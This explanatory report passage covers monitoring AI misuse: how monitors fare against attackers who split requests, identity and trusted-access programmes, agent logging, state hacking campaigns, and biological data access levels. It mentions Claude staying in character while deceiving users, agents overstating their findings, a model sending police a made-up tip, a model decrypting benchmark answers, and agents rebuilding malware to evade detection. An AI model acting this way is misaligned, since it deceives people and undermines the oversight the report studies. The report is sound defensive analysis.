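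| Policy | Attacks that succeeded, main test | Matched harmless requests blocked | Attacks that succeeded, new families | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Groups similar requests, then asks a model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judges a running summary (from DecomposedHarm) | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of requests, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

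All ten policies either failed to stop attacks or blocked too much harmless use. The monitor with perfect knowledge stopped every attack when it combined all users' requests, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the harmless ones. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked no harmless requests but stopped no attackers who used a new identity for each piece. A hypothetical monitor that also knew who would combine the answers made no mistakes.

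The poor results of the practical monitors are weaker evidence than they seem, because four of them relied on a small judging model (2 billion parameters) that read only the first 400 characters of the current request. The harmless requests began with standard introductory text, so the judge usually did not reach the actual question. A provider could build a better monitor. But the policy with perfect knowledge did not have this weakness, and its results support the main conclusion that recognising what people ask for is not enough.

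The monitors also did better when few harmless users wanted the same pieces. With one harmless request for each of the attacker's, the running-summary monitor held attackers' success on the new families to about 40% within both limits, although this rose to 84% when attackers could try five times. A provider may therefore have a much better chance of stopping attackers who need a rare laboratory technique than those who need help with common programming tasks.

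The conclusions rest on the assumptions that the attacker can obtain new identities the service can't link and can combine the answers out of its sight, and that harmless users request every piece in ways that look the same. The tasks are artificial, and the researchers chose the groupings themselves because no public data show how real users share answers. In practice, new identities take money and effort, and Anthropic linked thousands of accounts. But Alibaba needed millions of exchanges, while the test tasks needed only two to six answers each, which leaves a provider far fewer traces to compare.

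Sun and colleagues recommend supplementing monitoring with information that an attacker cannot easily fake, such as reliable identity checks, payment records, reputation or evidence of who receives an answer. Rate limits can make retries harder. A provider can also restrict how users use answers, for example by running code only in a sandbox or by opening some capabilities only to authorised users. Each of these measures also makes access more difficult for honest users.

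### Checking identities

An identity check makes new accounts harder to open. An operator can create an almost unlimited number of email addresses, but needs a different person or a convincing forgery for each passport. When Anthropic detects possible resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which operators of fraudulent accounts had exploited most.

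The identity check collects sensitive data. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* lists scans of government documents, photographs or videos, and templates of facial geometry, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, an outside company, Persona, holds the document and the selfie, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal. Student cards and employee badges don't qualify, so someone without a passport or similar document may be unable to pass.

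Verification also makes conversation records more sensitive. If the records leak, someone who discussed an illness under a made-up email address has some protection, but loses it if the account is tied to a passport. Checking only users who have already raised suspicion exposes fewer people to this risk, but everyone else can still open several accounts. Sun and colleagues also suggest privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle let users prove they are verified people without revealing their names.

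Identity checks also have gaps. The policy that Techzine described in June 2026 did not apply to business customers, although relays spread much of their traffic across business interfaces and cloud platforms. A verified customer can also resell access or have an access key stolen, so someone other than the person who was checked may be using the account.

### Vouching for scientists

Trusted access goes further than an identity check by opening sensitive capabilities only to users whose purpose and affiliation the provider has also examined. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose such a system for AI tools that design proteins and other biological material. They borrow from the rules against money laundering, under which banks verify customers and then watch their transactions. Their system has three tiers:

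1. A research institution confirms who the scientist is, approves the intended use and vouches for them. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust, asks for more from those that want riskier tools, and excludes people and organisations on government sanctions lists.
2. Software compares the tool's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If an output looks dangerous and the scientist's stated purpose does not explain it, the company can hold it for review.
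3. The company watches for behaviour that departs from the stated purpose over time. A person reviews the evidence before the company suspends anyone.

Users' stated purposes help distinguish harmless users from malicious ones when both send identical requests. For example, a vaccine developer has a reason to generate proteins that resemble parts of the influenza virus, but the same output would lead to a closer review of someone who registered to study mitochondrial genomes.

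An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tools can lose access for all its staff, so it has a reason to be careful. Independent researchers need an institution to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues consider this a small burden, since most designs need a laboratory to have any practical effect and scientists already seek approval for experiments. The burden may be larger for a new company or a university that the host does not know.

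*Know Your Scientist* acknowledges that its system cannot control tools people run on their own computers, that a state could set up a front institution, and that an insider could misuse genuine credentials slowly. A related difficulty is that the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases worked for real institutions, some on state-supported programmes, and their employers might gladly have vouched for them. In such cases the host's own assessment of the institution matters more than the institution's endorsement. The design has not been trialled, so nobody has yet measured how much misuse it would catch or how many honest scientists it would delay.

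### The current access programmes

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was shifting from restricting what its models could do towards checking who could use the most sensitive capabilities. One reason is that strict safeguards also hinder network defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

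OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is called Daybreak and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. Their tiers are similar:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking fixes | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing, vulnerability research | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
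| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

Approval does not remove all safeguards. OpenAI says Blue users still get the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Even Red organisations need separate approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every tier.

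Both programmes also try to stop approved customers from passing their access on to others. OpenAI forbids resale and any use on behalf of outside customers. Anthropic can separately approve a security firm to work for clients if the firm's own staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished results. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers send requests to the model themselves.

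Other rules protect accounts from thieves. Applicants for Anthropic's programme must replace access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 even the lowest tier will stop allowing long-lived keys. In the extortion case described earlier, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have forced them to steal another.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer must appoint someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI has also offered a specialised biology model to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

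Anthropic opened access to biologists more slowly. In August, its *Expanding support for scientists* reported that biologists outside its new programme were still limited to its Opus models. Anthropic was setting up the programme with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants. By November, vetted life scientists could apply to use Anthropic's most capable model for biology, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

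These programmes reduce the harm that strict classifiers do to professionals, but some of that harm still falls on people who cannot qualify. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's offensive-testing tier. To join Anthropic's, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but demand is delaying Red Team Access decisions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

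### Sharing signals between companies

No company sees everything an actor does, because the actor may also use other companies' models. The dating-app studio in Anthropic's September report used Claude to write as its invented people and other companies' models to suggest replies and edit pictures. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, used a different US company's model to solve hacking challenges and Claude to grade the answers. It had also tried to use Anthropic's Fable model, but switched to models that its staff thought had weaker safeguards. The virologists' relay sent requests to a competitor of Anthropic for the same reason.

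Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. These can help another company find the same actor before that company has gathered enough evidence on its own, and sharing sometimes helps Anthropic confirm its own findings. Sharing is less effective when actors can easily obtain new identities, as when the virologists' relay returned within days.

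Feldman and colleagues propose a stronger measure: companies that host biological tools would maintain a shared list of people and institutions they have banned for misuse, much as banks exchange information about suspicious customers. Without the list, banned users can move to a competitor, which may make a company hesitate to ban paying customers.

A shared list also spreads mistakes. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban one harmless user in a thousand, independently. A harmless person who used all five would almost never lose access to all of them. If every company automatically enforced the others' bans, the chance of losing all five would be about one in 200. An innocent scientist might lose every leading tool because of one company's error, and would need to find out which company to appeal to. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to the companies that adopt the system.

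Companies could reduce this risk by investigating an account that matches a shared signal instead of banning it on the match alone. Sharing an internet address or a pattern of requests also reveals less about a person than sharing their name and conversations. But addresses are reassigned and patterns go out of date, so the receiving company still needs its own evidence that the account belongs to the same actor.

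## Watching applications, agents and the computers they run on

Even a provider that knows who controls an account sees only the requests that reach its model and the model's replies. Someone else's software then shows those replies to customers, posts them online or runs them as commands. Deployment-level monitoring covers what that software does with the replies.

### A deception that no single exchange revealed

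The dating-app studio described earlier is the clearest example of misuse that is visible only in the finished product. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of more than 20 apps had talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person.

The studio also recruited real people and put their profiles in the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. These recruits did things Claude could not, such as making live video calls, which helped convince users the apps were genuine. Users got a limited number of messages and could pay for more. When the studio had no real person to offer, its servers invented likes and profile visits. They also kept a record of users who seemed to doubt that their match was human.

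None of this appeared in the exchanges. A company that openly sells AI companions might send the model much the same instructions, but its customers would know they were talking to software. The fraud was in the advertising and the payments. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character.

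Several companies each had part of the evidence:

| Party | What it could see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The role-play instructions, the conversations and some of the work on the apps |
| Other AI companies | Suggested replies for the paid workers, edited pictures |
| App stores | The apps, their publishers and their advertising |
| Cloud host | The customer renting the servers, and the traffic to and from them |
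| Users | Their own matches and payments |

Anthropic's evidence includes the studio's developer documentation, probably because the studio also used Claude to build the apps. If the studio had written them without Claude, Anthropic would have had only role-play conversations and a group of suspicious accounts. The accounts would not have revealed the fraud, though they might still have justified a ban, since most came through relays, which Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often catch.

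The app stores also had incomplete information, because the studio had designed the apps to hide some features during review. Anthropic sent Apple and Google the details and told the other AI companies how the studio had used their models.

A provider could look for this kind of deception by comparing an application's public description with the instructions it sends to the model. In this case, the advertising promised real people, and the instructions told Claude never to disclose that it was automated. To make the comparison, the provider has to know which product an account serves. It could require business customers to declare their products, but a studio that reaches the model through a relay would not declare anything.

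### Influence operations that wrote most of their content elsewhere

In the dating-app case, the provider at least had the messages that deceived people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that hid behind a research centre and fictitious journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly did not see the Russian operators use its models to create campaign content. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior.

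People produced much of the content. The operators controlled the research centre through a fake persona, "Mia Clark", and hired researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre, many containing original research. But the operators used ChatGPT for some of the deception. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) mentions fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

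OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far influence campaigns spread, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. Yet OpenAI saw mostly office paperwork. A classifier that judged each exchange separately would probably not have flagged someone editing a report for a manager.

The paperwork helped investigators because it described activities that had taken place elsewhere. OpenAI had seen similar paperwork before. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to keep their activities secret. But people who write to their superiors have reason to exaggerate, and the Russian operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check their claims against outside evidence. For example, the operators said they had posed as education officials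 in Lima and told schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. *Bot Mutiny* reports that OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

The Iranian operation was different because ChatGPT helped with the published text. The operators used it to improve articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. The articles might have been acceptable under a real author's name, but the operators submitted them under seven false names. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in roughly a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. Neither the editors nor OpenAI stopped the operation during those 15 months or so.

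The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that campaigns aimed at established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. Such campaigns are harder for a model provider to recognize, because an article that an editor has accepted looks less like misuse than a thousand near-identical comments.

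### What an agent's log should contain

Recording what an agent does is the closest equivalent to inspecting a finished product. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a security guide, recommends monitoring agents to find misuse and near misses, and lists more than a dozen commercial tools for this. It cites no measurements of how much misuse these tools catch.

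A useful log entry contains the time, the agent, the person or account it was acting for, the tool, the exact command and the result. Logging the result matters because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers whose agents, running on Claude, kept detailed notes on their progress and often overstated their findings. The agents reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so an investigator who trusted the notes would have counted break-ins that never happened.

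Logs of this kind also contain customers' data and sometimes passwords, so the business that keeps them has to restrict who can read them.

An agent identifier is a label that stays with an agent through all its actions, so an investigator can match log entries from different systems. If an agent hands parts of its work to other agents, each of them needs its own identifier and a reference to the agent that started it. Without these, the log contains many short jobs with no visible connection. In the espionage campaign, for example, the attackers' software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate agents. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a similar arrangement in a Chinese-speaking group that included university students. A lead agent divided the work among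 others running in parallel, and the group's system kept a memory of the campaign between sessions.

Identifiers can help people outside the company too. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". This was an accident, not misuse, but if the tip had carried an identifier, the police could have seen immediately that an agent had sent it and whom to contact.

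Attackers have no reason to label their agents honestly, so agent identifiers are most useful for tracing accidents, stolen accounts and misuse by an honest company's customers or staff.

### Alerts on sequences of actions

A log prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. Criminals described in Anthropic's September report went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A business that reviewed its logs the next morning would have been too late, so software has to check actions as they happen and pause the agent or alert a person.

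Many harmful actions look ordinary on their own, so alerting on combinations of actions can reduce false alarms. Suppose a company's agent performs 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 read customer records and 10 send data outside the company. Alerting on each of these reads and sends would produce 30 alerts a day. If the actions came in random order, alerting only when a send immediately followed a read would produce about one alert every five days.

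A thief may take other actions between reading data and sending it out. If the monitor looks for any send within 50 actions of a read, false alarms rise to about eight a day. The operator has to choose between missing thefts with more steps in between and reviewing more harmless work.

The order of an agent's actions is also rarely random. An agent that sends invoices repeatedly reads a customer's record and then emails that customer. A better rule for this agent would be to alert when it sends a customer's record to anyone but that customer. The monitor can use the agent's identifier to choose which rule to apply. Fitting rules to each agent may be the main advantage of monitoring in the deployed application, since the business knows what each agent is for and the model's developer usually has to guess.

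### The autonomous espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human help. In one typical operation, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, while a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

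The operators got the campaign started by telling Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing clients' defences, but the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Anthropic does not say which signal came first.

Its analysis describes two patterns that a provider can measure without interpreting the text. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, with several operations a second over long periods, which no person could do by hand. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, as expected of an agent sorting through stolen files. Both patterns are good evidence of an autonomous agent but weaker evidence of crime, because an authorised security test using the same sort of agent might well look similar.

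Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it is hard to say how late the detection was. The attackers had already broken into a handful of organisations. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, informed affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It does not say whether any victims had noticed the intrusion themselves.

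Banning the accounts could stop the attackers from using Claude, but could not remove them from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams continuing access after the initial attacks. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so the victims had to check their own computers to find out what else had happened.

The company said afterwards that it had improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It has not published a test of how much sooner these would have caught the campaign.

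### GTG-20006 and malware that agents rebuilt

A 2026 campaign shows the same problem from the victims' side. The activities of the actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, match public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The actor took email from at least eight organisations and, in a separate intrusion, more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

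The actor used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The human operators intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

Different companies noticed different parts of this operation. Security products detected some of the malware. Microsoft investigated how the actor had used suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests, and published its findings in July 2026. It attributed this part to a subgroup it calls Storm-2945 (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Anthropic could see how the actor built and maintained its tools, and described this in September.

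The publication dates do not show who noticed first. Anthropic does not say when it detected the actor or how long the actor had been using Claude, so the size of the thefts is the best available indication of how late the detection was.

Anthropic argues that when AI agents rebuild malware automatically, the burden shifts back onto defenders. Previously, when a security company published a way to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker had to do a lot of work to replace it. Suppose security companies take ten days to recognise each new version. If the attacker needs five days to rebuild it by hand, the attacker has no working version for a third of the time. If agents can rebuild it in two hours, that share falls to less than 1%.

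The argument applies most strongly to static detection, which recognises known files. Anthropic adds that attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory". A rebuilt program still has to do something on the victim's computer, such as copying email or sending files to an unfamiliar address, and software that watches for such behaviour may catch it even if the file is new. Martin also points out that Anthropic says phishing, stolen passwords, exposed services and software flaws remain central to successful attacks. Organisations can therefore still protect themselves with many of their existing defences.

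The model provider can also detect misuse from the rebuilding, which no single victim sees. An account that repeatedly asks for changes to a program because security products have flagged it deserves investigation. Some authorised testers do this too, so a provider would need to know whether the customer had permission.

### Duties of the developer, the business and the cloud host

These cases suggest dividing responsibility by who has the evidence. A model's developer can compare activity across many customers and connect the building of an application with its later use, so it should investigate such patterns and warn the other companies involved. But the developer cannot be expected to know what happened in an application it has never seen.

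The business that deploys the model has to record its agents' actions, limit what they may do and make sure someone responds to alerts. It should also watch its own use of the model. In the extortion case described earlier, the owner of the stolen access key might have noticed requests its staff never made, or a bill it could not explain.

Contracts already include some of these duties. Customers in OpenAI's biology programme must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and customers who store their own exchanges under Anthropic's new system must review the alerts. RAND refers companies to two US government guides, one on managing misuse risk and one on secure software development.

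A duty on the business does not help if the business is the offender, as the dating-app studio was. The cloud host then matters more, because it deals directly with the company renting its servers. It can check the company's identity, preserve records when it receives a credible report, and shut down servers that the AI provider's ban does not affect.

A good argument against asking hosts to do much more is that searching everything they store for misuse would intrude on far more people than a model provider does by screening its own service. Hosts store hospitals' files, companies' secrets and private messages, most of which are unrelated to AI. An investigation that begins with a specific report is easier to justify.

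### What compute providers can learn

How much a compute provider can see depends on what it sells. If it runs the model as a service, it processes users' prompts and the model's responses and can screen them. If it rents out a bare server, it normally sees the customer's payment details, the network traffic and how heavily the machine is being used. It could learn more by inspecting the machine, but honest customers pay for an assurance that it won't.

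Identity checks are most useful for finding out who is behind activity that another company has detected. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's case, for example, connected through a rented server in the United States. Anthropic saw an American internet address, but the company that rented out the server had a customer record. That record might be false, since the networks that supply fraudulent accounts also use stolen cards and invented identities.

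Workload patterns can reveal unusual activity. One of the criminals in Anthropic's report used ten Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Downloads on this scale would probably stand out from an ordinary website's traffic. But security researchers also collect apps in bulk to find the same mistakes and warn the developers. Anthropic does not say whether Amazon noticed anything.

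The amount of computing an operation uses is a poor indicator of the harm it causes. The dating-app network's 2.36 million messages in two weeks averaged about two a second. If the studio had used a small open-weight model, one server with a few AI chips could probably have written them all. The host would have seen a minor customer with a steady workload, even though the studio was deceiving 25,000 people.

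Large workloads are easier to notice, but they mostly indicate that someone is training a model or serving many users. To find misuse, a compute provider therefore has to combine workload patterns with the customer's stated business and outside reports. For example, it would have reason to question a customer that registered as a small accounting firm but downloads millions of apps.

### When the model runs on the user's own computer

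The developer of an open-weight model has no exchanges to screen and no account to ban. Clifford pointed out in 2023 that users could disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and cited research in which undoing the safety training of several models cost less than $200.

Some operations use both kinds of model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The finished platform ran on the customer's own computers with a local model that could write a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped Claude's help with the design but did not affect the platform.

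Anthropic learned of this platform only because the consultant used Claude to build it. If the consultant had used an open-weight model for that work too, no AI company would have seen any of it. The remaining evidence would have been with hosting services, the affected people and organisations, and any platforms where the output appeared.

**Hosting services** can help when someone runs an open-weight model on rented computers. A service that offers the model ready to use can apply the same classifiers and account checks as any other provider. But there is little evidence that hosts find misuse. They played a part in several of the cases above, but none was reported to have detected the misuse first. Hosts can do nothing when the model runs on the user's own machine, as in Mali.

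**Security software** on victims' computers works regardless of which model an attacker used. It detected GTG-20006's malware often enough that the actor automated the repairs. Security companies can also examine what attackers leave behind. Bot Mutiny summarises a case in which an attacker used Claude agents and an AI testing suite called ARTEX against South Korean banks. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed the use of ARTEX, and researchers found records of the attacker's Claude sessions in folders left open to the internet. An agent running on an open-weight model may keep similar records, and these could be the only ones that exist. But finding them depends on the attacker being careless, and usually happens after the attack has begun.

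**Platforms** can notice misuse when a model's output reaches other people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and impersonation schemes. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service can act on victims' complaints and on the behaviour of the scammers' accounts, so it could have noticed the group even if they had used an open-weight model.

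News outlets did less well against the false journalists, publishing their articles for more than a year. Editors can't reliably tell whether AI helped write a well-edited article, and many honest writers now use AI. Checking whether the author exists would have been more useful. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify content as AI-generated, might also help, but Clifford considered them more promising for images and music than for text.

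Investigators can also trace payments. Lautman recounts that in July 2026 the research group INPACT found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected with a Russian influence network in the Central African Republic. The invoices did not show what the network had used the models for. If the network had run a free model on its own computers, there would have been no invoices to find.

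## Watching access to sensitive data

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer for harmful biological work may still need specialised data that other people control, such as measurements of how mutations change a virus. These measurements are slow and expensive for laboratories to produce, and scientists often share them through online repositories. A repository can record who downloads which data, even when no AI company sees the project.

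### How data shapes what a model can do

Biological AI tools learn from large datasets and will probably continue to need them, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Two developers have tested leaving out some of this data. EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model, ESM3, with and without viral proteins, and the version without them did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. The team behind Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher who worked on this, says in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the model's results on the affected tasks were effectively random.

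But people can put the missing data back. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some of its authors trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The resulting model was better than the original at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out of an open-weight model is therefore weak protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on it.

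Watching for large downloads is much better suited to catching people who train models than to catching agents that look things up. Training or fine-tuning a model usually takes a lot of data, which someone downloads in bulk and uses on their own computers. The download appears in the repository's log, but a chatbot provider may see nothing. An agent looking up a fact may need only one record, which leaves a small, ordinary-looking entry in the log. But that record normally passes through the agent's model, where the provider can screen it.

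Agents may also find data that nobody told them to look for. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, trying to answer one question, found a benchmark's encrypted answers online and worked out how to decrypt them. Storing sensitive data somewhere obscure is unlikely to keep it from such a system.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026 Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for data about pathogens. The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond. The technical version of the proposal suggests these controls, most of which accumulate from one level to the next:

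| Level | Data | Access rule | Monitoring and security added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, anomaly detection, download limits, risk scores, a record of the user's stated intent |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, anomaly detection across institutions, watermarks |
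| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use | A secure research environment, decoy records, real-time risk scores, checks on how users type |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural strains | Screening in advance | A record of the data's origin, facial recognition, detection models trained across institutions |

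Anomaly detection compares a user's behaviour with what is normal. It might flag a sudden rise in downloads, a login from an unexpected country, or large downloads in the week before someone leaves their job. It doesn't need access to the content of anyone's work, so it is less intrusive than reading conversations. However, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that repositories lack good records of normal activity, which makes false alarms likely.

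Watermarks in the data could link a leaked copy to its source, though they are hard to preserve when someone edits the copy. A repository can also include decoys, which are false records that an honest researcher would have little reason to open. If an account opens one, the repository has an early warning of possible misuse.

At BDL-3 and above, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the computers that hold the data, and only checked results would leave. For models trained on highly hazardous data, the environment would also block the export of the model's parameters, since these can contain much of what the model learned from the data.

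The proposal applies only to new data. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their data before starting to collect it. A committee would review their decision by a fixed deadline, and the scientists could appeal. The rules would also apply to privately funded laboratories, which many US research rules do not cover.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect limits on access to sensitive data to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, because such data is harder to obtain than computing power and coding skill, which are now widely available. Measuring how a mutation affects a virus, for example, takes a laboratory and specialists. Pannu adds that academic biology depends on sharing models openly, so restricting a small amount of data may be more practical than restricting the models.

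The evidence for this is incomplete. ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse without viral sequences or proteins in their training data, but these fall mostly under BDL-1, the most lightly controlled of the restricted levels. Neither experiment removed the functional measurements that BDL-3 and BDL-4 are meant to protect. The proposal assumes these measurements matter most because a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genes alone. Yet some models already use only sequences, which are abundant, to predict how well a virus will replicate and spread. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels if sequences turn out to be enough.

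### Managed access to biological AI tools

A month earlier, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, published a companion proposal to check the people who use the finished tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) draws on case studies, interviews and a workshop to sort tools into four risk levels. A tool's level depends on what someone could misuse it for, and rises if the tool learned from new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

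| Risk level | Example | Who can download the full model | Who can use it on the host's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
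| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

The host establishes that a user is legitimate by checking their affiliation and either an email address or a phone number. If users also need a reason for access, the host might check a passport or hold a video call, and look for publications or other links to science. For a specific project, it might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague. These checks resemble those in *Know Your Scientist*, but here they become stricter as the tool becomes riskier.

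The host applies lighter checks to people who use the tool on its computers because it can watch what they do there. Even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of queries could reveal unusual use, such as a user of a general protein tool asking for designs related to a dangerous pathogen. If the host lets someone download the model, it can no longer monitor how that person uses it. A data repository also can't monitor how people use the data they download, which is why the higher BDLs keep the data in one place.

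Each proposal addresses a weakness in the other. Restricting a tool achieves little if its training data is public and a skilled user can afford to train a copy. The same is true of restricting data if someone with approved access trains a model on it and publishes the model. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological tools as a condensed form of their training data.

Some developers already follow parts of the NTI framework. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download its parameters. But most tool developers are university groups, and few can pay for hosting or for staff to check applicants. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, adds that promotion committees reward academics for publishing open code and models,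 and that most would give little credit for a restricted release.

### What repositories can already see

Scientists are used to access controls on health data, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite two programmes as precedents. All of Us, a health study run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has three tiers of access. Anyone can view summary statistics, registered researchers can analyse individual records, and a controlled tier adds genomic data. OpenSAFELY, a trusted research environment for patients' health records in England, publicly logs every job run on real data.

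This kind of log is more informative than a list of downloads because it records what people did with the data. An auditor could notice, for example, that a project approved to study asthma was analysing something unrelated. A download log records only which account took which files, and when. Neither kind records what happens to the results or files after they leave.

UK Biobank's experience in 2026 shows why it is important to monitor access to sensitive data. UK Biobank holds health data on about half a million volunteers. It required researchers to work on a restricted cloud platform, but they could still export files. In March it confirmed that researchers had sometimes put participants' data online by accident. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026) reports that one such dataset contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000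 people. In April, listings offering UK Biobank data for sale appeared on a Chinese consumer website owned by Alibaba.

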